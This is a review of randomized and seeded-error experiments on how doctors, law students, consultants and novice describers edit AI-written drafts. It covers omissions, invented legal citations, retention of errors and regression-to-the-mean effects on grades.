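### Students who wrote their own note first

If people leave errors in because they read the AI draft before thinking for themselves, writing their own version first might prevent those errors. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026) describes a trial at Yale's medical school in which students wrote first. All 104 first-year students wrote a note about an encounter with an actor playing a patient. 47 volunteers then received a note that an AI scribe (software that turns a recorded consultation into a medical note) had made from the same encounter, and could use as much of it as they liked to revise their own. Senior students scored both versions without knowing that some were revisions.

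The AI note made little difference. Scores were already high, and nine of the ten sections barely changed. In the other section, the opening statement of the patient's main complaint, the average score fell from 69 to 60 out of 100, and the number of unacceptable statements rose from three to seven. To get full marks, a student had to state how long the symptoms had lasted, and only eight of the 47 AI notes included this in that section. Some students apparently replaced their own complete statement with the AI's shorter one. If so, they introduced an omission into a correct text, even though they had done the thinking beforehand. The drop could also be due to chance, because ten sections were compared and the result was on the edge of significance.

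The weakest writers seemed to benefit. Of the 12 students with the lowest scores, nine improved, while eight of the 12 with the highest scores got worse. Much of this change would probably have happened without AI. Raters scored each note only once, so the bottom group included some students who had a harsh rater or wrote worse than usual that day, and their next score would tend to be higher. A group that revised its notes without seeing the AI's notes would have shown how much of the change was due to the AI.

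### How much these results can support

The best-supported finding is that drafts reduce omissions. Cardiologists and retina specialists both left out important content about half as often with AI help, and the ophthalmologists' edited answers were rated more complete. This makes sense, because language models write more than busy doctors do. The Yale students, who had 48 hours to write a full note, had much less to gain from a draft.

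The results for false statements conflict. Errors fell clearly in the cardiology trial, fell by an uncertain amount in the CT reports, and may have risen slightly in the retina specialists' replies. The oncologists' study doesn't show whether they rose or fell. None of the experiments with natural errors measured the retention rate (the share of a draft's errors that remain in the final document), so they can't be used to predict what would happen with better or worse drafts. The favourable results could have occurred even with checking as poor as that of the primary care doctors who missed about two thirds of flawed drafts, if few of the drafts were wrong.

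The small number of writers is a bigger weakness than the small number of documents. The six tasks involved 48 people in total: three radiologists, eight X-ray readers, six oncologists, 13 retina specialists, nine ophthalmologists and nine cardiologists. In groups this small, one unusually careful or hurried person can shift the average. According to the earlier power calculation, the CT experiment would need hundreds of reports per arm to detect the difference it observed.

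Small experiments are also likely to miss rare but dangerous errors. If editing left a life-threatening mistake in one reply in 200, there would be an almost 50% chance that none of the 144 directly edited cataract answers contained one. At the same rate, a clinic whose doctors send 1,000 edited replies a week would send about five with a life-threatening mistake.

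## Randomized trials of AI assistance in legal writing

In randomized trials at American law schools, students with access to AI usually finished their work faster than students without it, and with newer tools they often got better grades too. In one trial, however, students using a general-purpose model handed in more invented material than students working without AI.

The radiologists in the CT experiment received finished drafts containing errors the researchers had planted. Most of the law students instead received access to an AI tool and decided what to ask it, how often to ask again and how much of its answers to use. Comparing them with unaided students therefore shows the effect of having the tool, which is what a law firm wants to know before buying one. But this design makes it hard to work out how many of the AI's mistakes the students corrected.

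### GPT-4 saved time but barely changed grades

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave 60 University of Minnesota students four assignments of the kind junior lawyers get. The students drafted a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a contract between a homeowner and a house painter, an employee handbook page on breaks for pumping breast milk, and a memo advising a client whether a product needed an allergen warning. Half could use GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other half for the handbook page and the memo. Everyone first took about two hours of training, where they were told to think about each assignment themselves before turning to GPT-4.

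One of the researchers graded each task without knowing who had used GPT-4. The students recorded their own time.

| Task | Grade without GPT-4 (out of 4) | Grade with GPT-4 | Minutes without | Minutes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 |
| Employee handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 |

All four time savings were statistically significant, but the only significant change in grade was the gain on the contract, which was about two thirds of the step from a B to a B+. For the memo, which required students to read four court cases and give advice, the 95% interval for the change in grade runs from a loss of 0.34 grade points to a gain of 0.18.

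The instructions probably encouraged students to use AI to save time rather than to improve their work. Choi and colleagues told them that the client wanted a low bill, and that they should stop as soon as they would be comfortable giving the work to a supervising lawyer. Students also received a flat fee, so nobody earned more by working longer. If a lawyer used the 39 minutes saved on the complaint to check it, the complaint might have been better and taken no longer than it would have without AI.

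#### Did GPT-4 help weak students most?

Choi and colleagues conclude that it did, at least for the complaint and the contract. In an earlier experiment with law exams, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) found that students at the bottom of the class gained a great deal from GPT-4, while those at the top did worse with it. Duncan, in *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI*, puts the gain for low performers at 45% and the loss for top performers at 20%.

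The 48 students in that experiment took one exam without AI and a later one with it, so *regression to the mean* could explain some of the pattern. Very high and very low scores are partly luck, as with the Yale students' notes, so a student's next score tends to be closer to the average with or without AI.

The 2024 trial has a partial safeguard against this. Choi and colleagues compared how well a student's grade on one unaided task predicted their grade on another unaided task and on a task done with GPT-4. Luck weakens both predictions, so if the second is weaker, the difference should be due to GPT-4. When students wrote the complaint unaided, each additional grade point on their other unaided task predicted 0.66 more points on the complaint. When they used GPT-4, it predicted only 0.16 more. For the contract, the figures were 0.56 and 0.19.

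But the two predictions use grades from different tasks. Students who wrote the complaint unaided had also written the contract unaided, so their contract grade was the predictor. For students who wrote the complaint with GPT-4, the predictors were their handbook and memo grades, which may be weak predictors of a student's other work. Among students who did both tasks unaided, a memo grade one point higher went with a handbook grade only 0.01 points higher. GPT-4 may well have narrowed the gap between strong and weak students, but the choice of tasks could have produced part of the effect.

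The exam experiment also included GPT-4 alone. With basic prompts, it performed about as well as a mediocre student, but with the best prompts, it scored higher than both the average student without access to it and the average student with access. As with the chest X-ray templates, people's contributions sometimes made the AI's work worse.

### Better grades and more hallucinations

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer tools. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. Vincent AI, from the legal publisher vLex, looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. The 127 students, from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan, completed six assignments with o1-preview, with Vincent AI, or without AI. Two law firms and the two schools paid for the trial, and OpenAI and vLex gave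 the students free access to their products.

LawNext, a legal technology site, reports that the quality of the students' work rose on four of the six assignments, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. Both tools also saved time on five of the six. Their writing became clearer, better organised and more professional, and with o1-preview their legal analysis improved on three assignments. Neither tool raised the quality of a non-disclosure agreement, the only assignment that involved drafting a deal rather than arguing a dispute.

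Schwarcz says in an American Arbitration Association interview, *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, that these gains extended to strong students. This differs from the results with GPT-4. *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by a co-author of the trial, reports that correcting AI-assisted work had often taken longer than writing it directly or had led to worse results, especially for highly skilled lawyers.

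Accuracy improved much less clearly than the writing did. The one exception was an assignment to analyse a single complaint that the researchers supplied. Students using o1-preview were more accurate on that assignment, perhaps because the complaint contained all the necessary information and they could check the model's answer against a few pages.

#### The number of hallucinations

A *hallucination* is a false statement or source that a language model makes up, such as a court case that never happened. According to LawNext, there were 11 hallucinations in work done with o1-preview and three in work done with Vincent. The abstract of the 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* adds that students without AI produced roughly as many as Vincent's users, so about three. Only a model can hallucinate by this definition, so the graders apparently also counted some human mistakes, such as misquoting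 a case or misstating what it decided.

If every student completed all six assignments and a third fell under each condition, there were about 254 assignments per condition. That gives an average of 0.043 hallucinations per assignment with o1-preview and 0.012 without AI. The net error difference for hallucinations is therefore about +0.03 with o1-preview, or one extra hallucination in every 32 assignments, and about zero with Vincent.

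The evidence for the extra hallucinations is fairly weak because the counts are small. If two conditions were equally prone to hallucinations, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. That calculation treats the hallucinations as independent, so the evidence is even weaker if one student put several invented cases into the same memo.

The counts also depend on how thoroughly graders check the citations. Graders can tell that a case doesn't exist by searching for its name, but they have to read a real case to tell whether it supports the argument. All three counts could therefore be too low, and a thorough check might change the ratio between them. For example, Vincent's users may have cited real cases for claims those cases don't support.

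#### Why grades can rise anyway

Hallucinations were so rare that it hardly matters how graders weighed them against fluency and organisation, even though a well-written memo with one invented case can earn a higher grade than a clumsy memo with none. If all 11 hallucinations had been in separate submissions and graders had given each of those a zero, the average grade for work with o1-preview would have fallen by only about 4%. The reported gains on the four assignments that improved were 10% to 28%, so most of them would still have shown an average improvement unless the hallucinations were concentrated in one or two assignments.

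A law firm can't average its documents in this way. If it files 254 briefs and 11 cite invented cases, the clarity of the other 243 doesn't help the clients whose briefs contain the invented cases. Judges have sanctioned lawyers for a single such brief, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a count of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving material that AI fabricated.

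Both tools date from 2024, and newer models may hallucinate less. But the averaging problem would remain, because rarer hallucinations would affect an average grade less.

### Why the retention rate remains unknown

The 11 hallucinations remained after students had finished with the model's answers. Calculating a retention rate also requires the number in the original answers. If o1-preview had produced 12, the students removed only one and the retention rate was 92%, which would suggest that they hardly checked anything. If it had produced 110, they removed 99 and the rate was 10%, which would suggest that they checked rather well.

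Researchers can count the errors in the AI's original answers only if those answers are saved. In the GPT-4 trial, students used the model through a website that Choi and colleagues had built, and such a site can record every exchange. Researchers would then have to check each answer for errors and trace which errors ended up in the student's document.

Even with complete records, it is harder to tell which errors students caught when they prompt the AI themselves than when they edit a fixed draft. A student might ask for three versions of an argument and use only one. If the other two each cite an invented case, the student may have caught both errors or just preferred the style of the version they used. Counting those errors as caught would make the retention rate look low. It is better to count only the errors in passages that the student copied into the document. Students who ask different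 questions also get different errors, so a low rate might mean that a student checked carefully or only that the errors were easy to spot.

As in the cardiology trial, the net comparison doesn't depend on the retention rate. If all 11 hallucinations came from the model, students using o1-preview would have had to remove nearly three quarters of them to have as few as students working without AI.

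### Using AI to summarize the law

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, a 2026 paper by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, tests whether AI helps people understand legal sources or only lets them avoid reading them. As Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes, about 100 second- and third-year students at Minnesota completed four tasks in a row:

| Task | Time limit | Who could use AI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
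|---|---|---|
| Write a memo summarizing the law in five sources | 75 minutes | Half the students, chosen at random |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Write a second memo applying the law to a client's problem | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everybody |

Only the first task compares AI-assisted writing with unassisted writing. The AI group uploaded the sources, asked Gemini to derive the rule, and was told to check its answer against the sources and ask follow-up questions. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that this group finished sooner and wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better than the unassisted group's. The improvement in quality is far larger than the one from GPT-4 two years earlier, although the assignment was also different.

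Part of the gain may reflect the time limit. In a discussion of *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a reader objected that students without AI had too little time to absorb the material. One of the paper's authors replied that the sources ran to only 12 pages, that the team had tested the limit beforehand, and that the unaided students used an average of 69.46 of their 75 minutes. An average that close to the maximum suggests that many students were still working near the end. The author accepts that some would have done better with more time, but points out that lawyers often work to tight deadlines too. The result therefore applies best to lawyers under time pressure. With several hours, the unaided students would probably have made fewer mistakes, and the advantage of AI would have been smaller.

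The students who had used AI for the first memo also wrote better second memos, although nobody had AI for that task. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Schwarcz attributes the result to a better understanding of the law, because the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo. However, students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so some of the advantage may have come from having better notes. Errors could carry over in the same way if Gemini misstated a rule in the first memo and the student missed it.

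### Strong memos that got worse in revision

In the last task, students used Gemini to revise their own memos. Weak memos improved, but strong ones often got slightly worse. The concern here is errors that the AI introduces and the writer accepts. For example, a doctor might write "take one tablet a day for seven days, even if you feel better", and accept a smoother version that says "complete the full course". The new sentence isn't false, but the patient no longer knows when to stop.

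Schwarcz suspects that something like this happened. In the interview with the American Arbitration Association, Schwarcz says that AI can subtly make wording less precise, and that writers overlook this because they know what they meant. The students were also near the end of a demanding three-hour session and had only 20 minutes, so they may have relied on Gemini too much. Schwarcz calls this explanation speculation because the data can't confirm it.

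#### How much regression to the mean could explain

Because of regression to the mean, some strong memos would have received lower grades the second time even if nobody had changed a word.

The effect should be smaller here than between two separate exams. A student who happens to think of a brilliant argument in the first exam may not think of one in the second, but one in a memo is still there when the student starts revising. The only luck that disappears is luck in the grading, such as a grader's generous mood, and any luck in the revision itself.

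The size of the effect depends on the *reliability* of the grades, which is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between memos. If revision changes nothing, then a group of memos whose first grades average *z* standard deviations above the mean should change by

−(1 − reliability) × *z*

The top quarter of normally distributed grades averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If the grades had a reliability of 0.8, memos in that quarter would lose an average of 0.2 × 1.27, or about 0.25 standard deviations. The standard deviation without AI on the client memo in the GPT-4 trial was 0.69, so the loss there would be about 0.17 grade points.

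The table also shows what would happen if AI truly improved every memo by 0.2 standard deviations. All changes are in standard deviations of the first grades.

| Reliability of grades | Top quarter, no real change | Top quarter, every memo improves by 0.2 | Bottom quarter, every memo improves by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.13 | +0.07 | +0.33 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | −0.05 | +0.45 |
| 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.31 | +0.71 |
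| 0.39 | −0.78 | −0.58 | +0.98 |

At a reliability of 0.8 or lower, a tool that helped everyone equally would seem to help weak writers a lot and harm strong ones, which is the pattern in the trial. The lowest figure in the table, 0.39, measures how well graders agreed on the correctness of emergency discharge notes. Graders using a detailed rubric may agree much more closely, and at a reliability of 0.9, regression to the mean would explain only a very small decline among strong writers. With about 25 memos in the top quarter and a reliability of 0.8, luck in grading could move their average by roughly another quarter of a standard deviation in either direction.

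Schwarcz doesn't mention regression to the mean in the interview. Midwest Frontier AI says that revision made people more average but didn't change the overall ranking, which may count against this explanation. If individual students stayed in nearly the same order, luck in grading can't have been important, because it would have reshuffled them. But if "overall ranking" means only that the strong group stayed ahead of the weak group, regression to the mean remains a good explanation.

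The researchers could separate the two explanations by having each original memo graded twice, using one grade to identify the strong memos and the other as the baseline for measuring change. They could also compare the spread of grades before and after revision. If AI moved everyone's grades towards the middle, the spread should shrink, whereas regression to the mean alone would leave it about the same.

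Even a real decline in the good memos wouldn't prove that AI caused it, because everyone revised with Gemini. Equally tired students who spent the 20 minutes revising alone might also have spoiled some good memos, or might have left them almost untouched. Lawyers who are happy with a memo could reduce the risk by asking AI for a list of suggested changes rather than a new version, so that they have to decide on each one.

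### Highlighting and summaries

Some legal tools help people read documents rather than write them. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) asked 206 law students to find passages in legal complaints and judge the quality of the complaints. Some students saw highlighting added by an AI model, some a one-sentence summary it had written, some both and some neither. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, and the model was already in commercial use.

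Highlighting cut the time by about 30% without lowering any measure of quality. Summaries made no difference, and students who had both summaries and highlighting saved less time than those who had only highlighting. The summary may have added reading without helping them find anything.

Highlighting can't add a false sentence to a document because it leaves the original text unchanged. It can cause omissions if readers skip an important paragraph that the model failed to mark. This experiment gives some reassurance about omissions, but the students were finding and judging passages rather than writing a document that could leave something out.

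Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier test that is closer to editing. Two legally trained employees checked AI-written summaries of complaints for correctness, sometimes with colours showing which words in the complaint had most influenced the model. The colours reduced the average checking time from 148 seconds to 83, and the employees said they trusted the summaries more. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many wrong summaries they approved. The colours could save time by making the evidence easier to find, but editors who check faster because the colours look convincing may leave more errors in.

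### Practising lawyers and judges

All these trials used students. Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that the Minnesota team hasn't tested experienced lawyers mainly because of the cost. A trial like the one with Gemini would need about 100 lawyers for three hours each. At $300 an hour, their time alone would cost $90,000.

Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to benefit more from AI because they are used to judging other people's drafts. Evidence from radiology partly supports this, since senior radiologists missed far fewer errors than residents did. But senior lawyers presumably also make fewer errors when they write unaided. A senior lawyer could therefore be much better than a student at correcting AI drafts and still make fewer errors writing from scratch.

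The randomized trials with judges that Nielsen and colleagues review tested risk scores rather than AI drafts. These scores are software estimates of, for example, how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. In Dane County, Wisconsin, giving judges the scores had little effect on their decisions, according to preliminary results. In Polk County, Iowa, the scores made both lenient and harsh decisions more common.

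Judges may be more prone to automation bias when reviewing drafted rulings than the Wisconsin result on risk scores suggests. A judge can ignore a risk score without doing any extra work, because the judge still has to make the decision. But a judge who disagrees with a drafted ruling has to rewrite it, and one who doesn't read it closely can simply sign it.

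## Experiments with consultants, researchers and other writers

Outside medicine and law, researchers have mostly measured how fast people write with AI and how highly graders rate the result. AI usually improves both. Two experiments also examined errors. In one, consultants who used an AI system on a business case designed to mislead it gave wrong advice more than twice as often as consultants who worked without it. In the other, most novices who edited AI-written descriptions of videos left in some subtle errors.

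### Professional writing that nobody fact-checked

The best-known early experiment is Noy and Zhang's *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). They gave 453 professionals two writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Everyone did the first task alone, and a random half could use ChatGPT for the second. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

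Access to ChatGPT cut the average time from 27 minutes to about 16 and raised grades by 0.45 standard deviations. These results concern graded quality, not factual accuracy. Noy and Zhang chose tasks that didn't depend on precise facts. They thought making people look up one or two facts would feel artificial, and checking every claim in an open-ended research task would cost too much.

Their records of how people edited are more useful for judging how many errors would remain. Of the participants with access, 33% said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unchanged, and 53% said they had edited it. The researchers saved a copy of each text every minute, so they could see how long the editing took. People who edited worked for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in a large block of text, though most spent two minutes or less. Most changes were superficial, such as filling in a placeholder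 or moving a sentence. The finished texts scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output, and people who spent longer editing didn't get better grades.

When people change almost nothing in a draft, they keep nearly all of its errors (a retention rate close to 100%) and add hardly any. The net error difference is then roughly *d* − *w*, the errors in the draft minus the errors in unassisted writing, and it depends far more on the AI system than on the editor. This experiment used GPT-3.5, which was not a reliable source of facts. People who edited a current model's drafts just as lightly would end up with far fewer errors.

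Participants received a $10 fee and could earn up to $14 more in bonuses based on their grades, which gave them a reason to do well. But the graders weren't checking facts, so time spent checking them would probably have earned participants nothing.

Noy and Zhang also let some participants use ChatGPT to revise text they had written unaided. About a fifth replaced their text with ChatGPT's version, 17% used ChatGPT to edit it, and the rest kept it as it was. People therefore often left a finished text alone whether they or ChatGPT had written it, which suggests that trust in AI isn't the only reason people edit lightly.

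### Abstracts by people and by AI

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* tested more directly whether people treat human and AI drafts differently. The researchers asked 297 people with a background in computer science to revise three abstracts each, with extracts from each paper alongside. Some people got the authors' published abstracts, and others got abstracts that GPT-4o had written from the same extracts. The researchers told about half of each group where the text came from.

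Participants received $15, plus another $15 if reviewers accepted a randomly chosen abstract of theirs. Three reviewers, mostly graduate students, judged each abstract without knowing its source, and the majority decided whether to accept it.

| | Human-written, source hidden | Human-written, source disclosed | AI-written, source hidden | AI-written, source disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average characters changed | 310 | 248 | 245 | 211 |
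| Abstracts accepted | 73.0% | 73.6% | 70.6% | 77.3% |

People changed a fifth less of an abstract when they knew a human had written it, perhaps because they hesitated to correct an expert. They also changed slightly less when they knew it came from AI, although that difference could be chance. The paper concludes that disclosure led to more extensive edits of AI text, but its averages show the opposite. Labeling a text as AI-written may therefore do little to make editors more thorough.

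Unlike the other participants, people with doctorates changed AI-written abstracts more than human-written ones when they didn't know the source. They may have seen faults that less experienced writers missed, or just disliked the style.

The reviewers' verdicts hardly differed between the four groups. The largest gap, between AI-written abstracts with and without disclosure, fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.08). The researchers suggest that people edited more carefully when they knew that AI had written the text. If so, the kind of edit mattered here, not the amount, because these people changed fewer characters, even though more heavily edited abstracts generally did better.

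The scoring may have favoured heavy editing. Reviewers saw each revised abstract next to the published one and rated it on a slider that started at 50 and ran from 0 (worse) to 100 (better). Only a score above 50 counted as a vote to accept. Someone who received a published abstract and sensibly left it alone would have deserved exactly 50, which counted as a rejection.

Reviewers graded quality by judging whether the new version of an abstract did justice to the research idea. They could have noticed a false claim by comparing the two abstracts, but nobody counted errors, and nobody wrote an abstract from scratch. The trial therefore shows that editors can bring AI-written and human-written abstracts to about the same standard in reviewers' judgment, but not whether either kind ends up with more mistakes than an abstract that the same person writes unaided.

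### Essays and stories with fewer language errors

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, did count errors, but only errors of grammar and spelling. They asked 379 people to write an argumentative essay or a story of 200 to 250 words in one of three ways:

- **Independent:** the person wrote without AI.
- **Human-led:** the person wrote the text and could send passages to ChatGPT for polishing.
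- **AI-led:** ChatGPT wrote the first version, and the person could ask for changes, edit it or add to it.

According to an automatic checker, human-led essays had about 2.9 fewer language errors than independent ones, and AI-led essays had about 2.6 fewer. Stories also had fewer errors with either kind of help. People can therefore get this benefit by writing the text themselves and having AI polish it. However, the law students' strong memos got slightly worse in revision, which suggests that polishing has its own risks. Polishing also saved no time in this experiment, while starting from ChatGPT's draft saved nearly four minutes per essay.

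The checker couldn't detect false statements. One essay topic was whether governments should tax junk food more heavily, and an essay that cited an invented study on this could have received a perfect score. People who had written AI-led texts were less willing than independent writers to take responsibility if someone criticised their text for misinformation. People who feel less responsible for a text may check it less, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

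The comparison is also not fully random, because each person could choose between writing alone for $3 and writing with AI for a random amount between $1.50 and $4.50. Their choices showed that, on average, they would give up $0.85 to have ChatGPT write the first version, but only $0.10 to have it polish their own. People who chose AI may have been different writers from those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for education, confidence and several other characteristics, which reduces this problem without removing it. Less confident writers generally valued AI more. If they also make more language errors, the experiment may understate how many errors AI prevents.

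### A business case that misled the AI system

Accuracy and graded quality can move in opposite directions. Dell'Acqua and colleagues showed this in an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (first released as a working paper in 2023). They gave some consultants GPT-4, others GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts, and the rest no AI.

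About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks about launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Human graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for quality, not factual accuracy. The average score was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the introduction. Consultants with AI also completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster.

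#### How the case worked

The other 373 consultants had to tell a company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with people inside the company. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how to interpret it. In an invented example, one brand's sales might be growing fastest, but a manager mentions in an interview that most of the growth came from a contract that has just ended.

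A consultant who carefully read the spreadsheet and the interviews could find the right brand, but GPT-4, given both along with the instructions, tended to recommend the wrong one. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested and revised the tasks several times to make sure AI would help with the shoe launch and do poorly on this case.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction to prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
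| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time in minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Average grade for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

In this part, 35% of consultants in the two AI groups combined recommended the wrong brand, compared with 15.5% of those without AI. A rough 95% interval for the difference is 11 to 28 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Graders found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even though they were wrong more often.

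The introduction to prompts didn't help consultants catch the mistake. Those who received it were wrong more often than those who had only GPT-4, although that gap could be chance (*p* is about 0.08). Low stakes don't seem to explain the result either, because the bottom 5% of performers didn't get a form of recognition that counts towards annual bonuses, and the firm told supervisors about the top 20%.

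#### How the case resembles a seeded error

The consultants' task resembles an experiment with seeded errors because the researchers knew in advance which mistake to look for. The consultants' own files contained evidence against the mistake, so accepting it fits the definition of automation bias. Unlike most experiments with seeded errors, this one also had a group that worked on the same case without AI.

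But each consultant wrote their own prompts, so they didn't all edit the same flawed draft. Some may have received the right answer, and others may have asked only for help with the wording. Calculating a retention rate would require checking the saved conversations to see who was given the wrong brand. If GPT-4 recommended it to everyone, the retention rate was at most 35%, compared with a break-even rate of 15.5%, the share of unaided consultants who chose wrongly. Consultants with AI would then have rejected the wrong brand about two thirds of the time, but they still chose wrongly more often than the unaided consultants.

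The case could also mislead consultants working without AI, who might rely on the spreadsheet and skim the interviews, as GPT-4 in effect did. By contrast, changing "seven days" to "ten days" in a draft reply to a patient can't mislead a doctor who never sees the draft.

As with seeded errors, the net effect in practice depends on how often such cases occur. Suppose consultants are wrong on 5% of ordinary cases without AI and 2% with it. Using AI would then increase wrong recommendations overall only if more than about 13% of cases were as misleading as this one. The consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and a current model would probably solve the case, so the result is better evidence of how professionals respond to a convincing wrong answer than of how often they will receive one.

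### Small errors in descriptions of videos

Unlike the consultants, who had to get one central conclusion right, editors of ordinary drafts more often have to catch a wrong detail in a mostly correct text. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, using audio description, narration that tells blind people what is happening on screen.

Thirty people with no experience of audio description each worked on five videos of about two minutes. Each person described one of two cooking videos from scratch and edited AI drafts for the other four videos. Two of those drafts were weak, because the researchers had only told GPT-4o to describe each scene. The other two were better, because the researchers had also given the model professional guidelines, the soundtrack's transcript and its own descriptions of earlier scenes.

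People took an average of 38 minutes on the cooking videos when writing from scratch, 30 with a weak draft and 14 with a better one. Do and colleagues didn't grade the finished descriptions or count all their errors, but the experiment does show what happened to several naturally occurring errors in the drafts.

#### Errors that most editors kept

In a video about folding an origami fish, the better draft contained the instruction "turn the paper 45 degrees", although the person in the video turns it 90 degrees. Only one of 13 editors corrected this, so about 92% kept the error. In a neuroscience lesson, the better draft described a black circle as being around the centre of the neuron, when it was around the centre of one part of the neuron. Only two of 15 editors changed that description, so about 87% kept the error.

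Do and colleagues picked these two errors to illustrate what editors miss, so typical errors were probably retained less often. For the same origami video, participants did correct a draft that described a horizontal fold as diagonal. The direction of a fold is probably easier to see than the exact angle of a turn.

Nobody described the origami or neuroscience videos from scratch, so the rate of either error without a draft is unknown. A novice writing alone might have written "turn the paper", which is vague but not wrong. Drafts can add errors by including precise details that an unaided writer would not have attempted.

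#### An omission that editing made more common

One cooking video displayed the instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, but neither draft included it. This omission allows a direct comparison with unassisted writing.

| | Included the baking powder | Left it out |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 14 of 16 | 12.5% |
| Edited the better draft | 5 of 8 | 37.5% |
| Edited the weak draft | 1 of 6 | 83% |

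For this omission, the net error difference was +0.25 with the better draft and +0.71 with the weak one. The gap between the better draft and writing from scratch could easily be due to chance. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the weak draft's less than 1% of the time, but that figure overstates the evidence because the researchers singled out this ingredient after seeing the results.

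In several clinical experiments, drafts reduced omissions because they contained things that doctors had left out. Here, both drafts lacked something that most people writing alone included. The drafts may still have reduced omissions overall. Eight of the 30 participants said that drafts helped them notice things they might have missed, but Do and colleagues didn't count every omission.

People working on the weak draft were the least likely to add the ingredient, even though they had the most reason to distrust what they were reading. Across all the videos, people deleted an average of 11.3 passages from each weak draft and 1.1 from each better one. More than four fifths of the deleted passages repeated other parts of the description. Do and colleagues suggest that this correcting left people less likely to notice what was missing. If so, a draft with many obvious faults can give editors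 more work without making them better at finding the less obvious ones.

An editor could fix one flaw in a draft and still repeat another. In a clip from the animated film *Tangled*, one editor noticed that the weak draft didn't mention a character hiding, and added a sentence about it. The new sentence called her "the woman", as the draft did, instead of naming her as Rapunzel, the film's heroine, which looks like anchoring.

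#### Errors that editors introduced

Editing also added mistakes. One draft described golden fritters with chili sauce on a white plate. An editor rewrote this in a livelier style and suggested serving the fritters with ketchup. The video showed a red sauce but never identified it, either on screen or in the soundtrack. The draft's "chili sauce" came from the text that accompanied the video on YouTube. The software had given that text to the model, but the editing page didn't show it, so the editor couldn't tell that the detail came from a source.

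## Experiments that plant errors but have no unassisted arm

Dell'Acqua and colleagues could show that GPT-4 made consultants do worse on a case because other consultants had worked on the same case without it. Two medical experiments with planted errors had no such group, so they don't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. In one, primary care doctors left the error in about two thirds of the flawed drafts they reviewed. In the other, wrong suggestions from ChatGPT lowered doctors' scores for diagnostic reasoning by 14 percentage points.

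### Four flawed replies to patients

Biro and colleagues, from the hospital group MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the US Naval Research Laboratory, published the first experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Its 20 doctors came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project. Each received the same 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". The researchers then checked whether the errors planted in four of the drafts remained, so the result is a true retention rate.

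Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors:

- a typing mistake in the name of a medicine
- out-of-date guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin

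At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four.

Doctors could catch the misspelt medicine just by reading carefully. In the proofreading experiment by Schotter and colleagues, people looking for non-words missed 11% of them, whereas at least 65% of these doctors sent the misspelt name. Some may have noticed it and not bothered to fix it, since the researchers scored only corrections. Doctors could catch the vaccine error only if they knew that the guidance had changed, and those who didn't know would probably have given the same outdated advice when writing from scratch. To catch the other two errors, doctors had to make a diagnosis from the patient's message, not just check that the reply sounded sensible.

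Between seven and nine doctors sent each flawed draft unchanged. The other 11 to 13 edited it, but only five to seven of them removed the error, so roughly half of those who edited a flawed draft changed something else and left the error in. A clinic that assumes every edited draft has been checked would overestimate how many errors its doctors catch.

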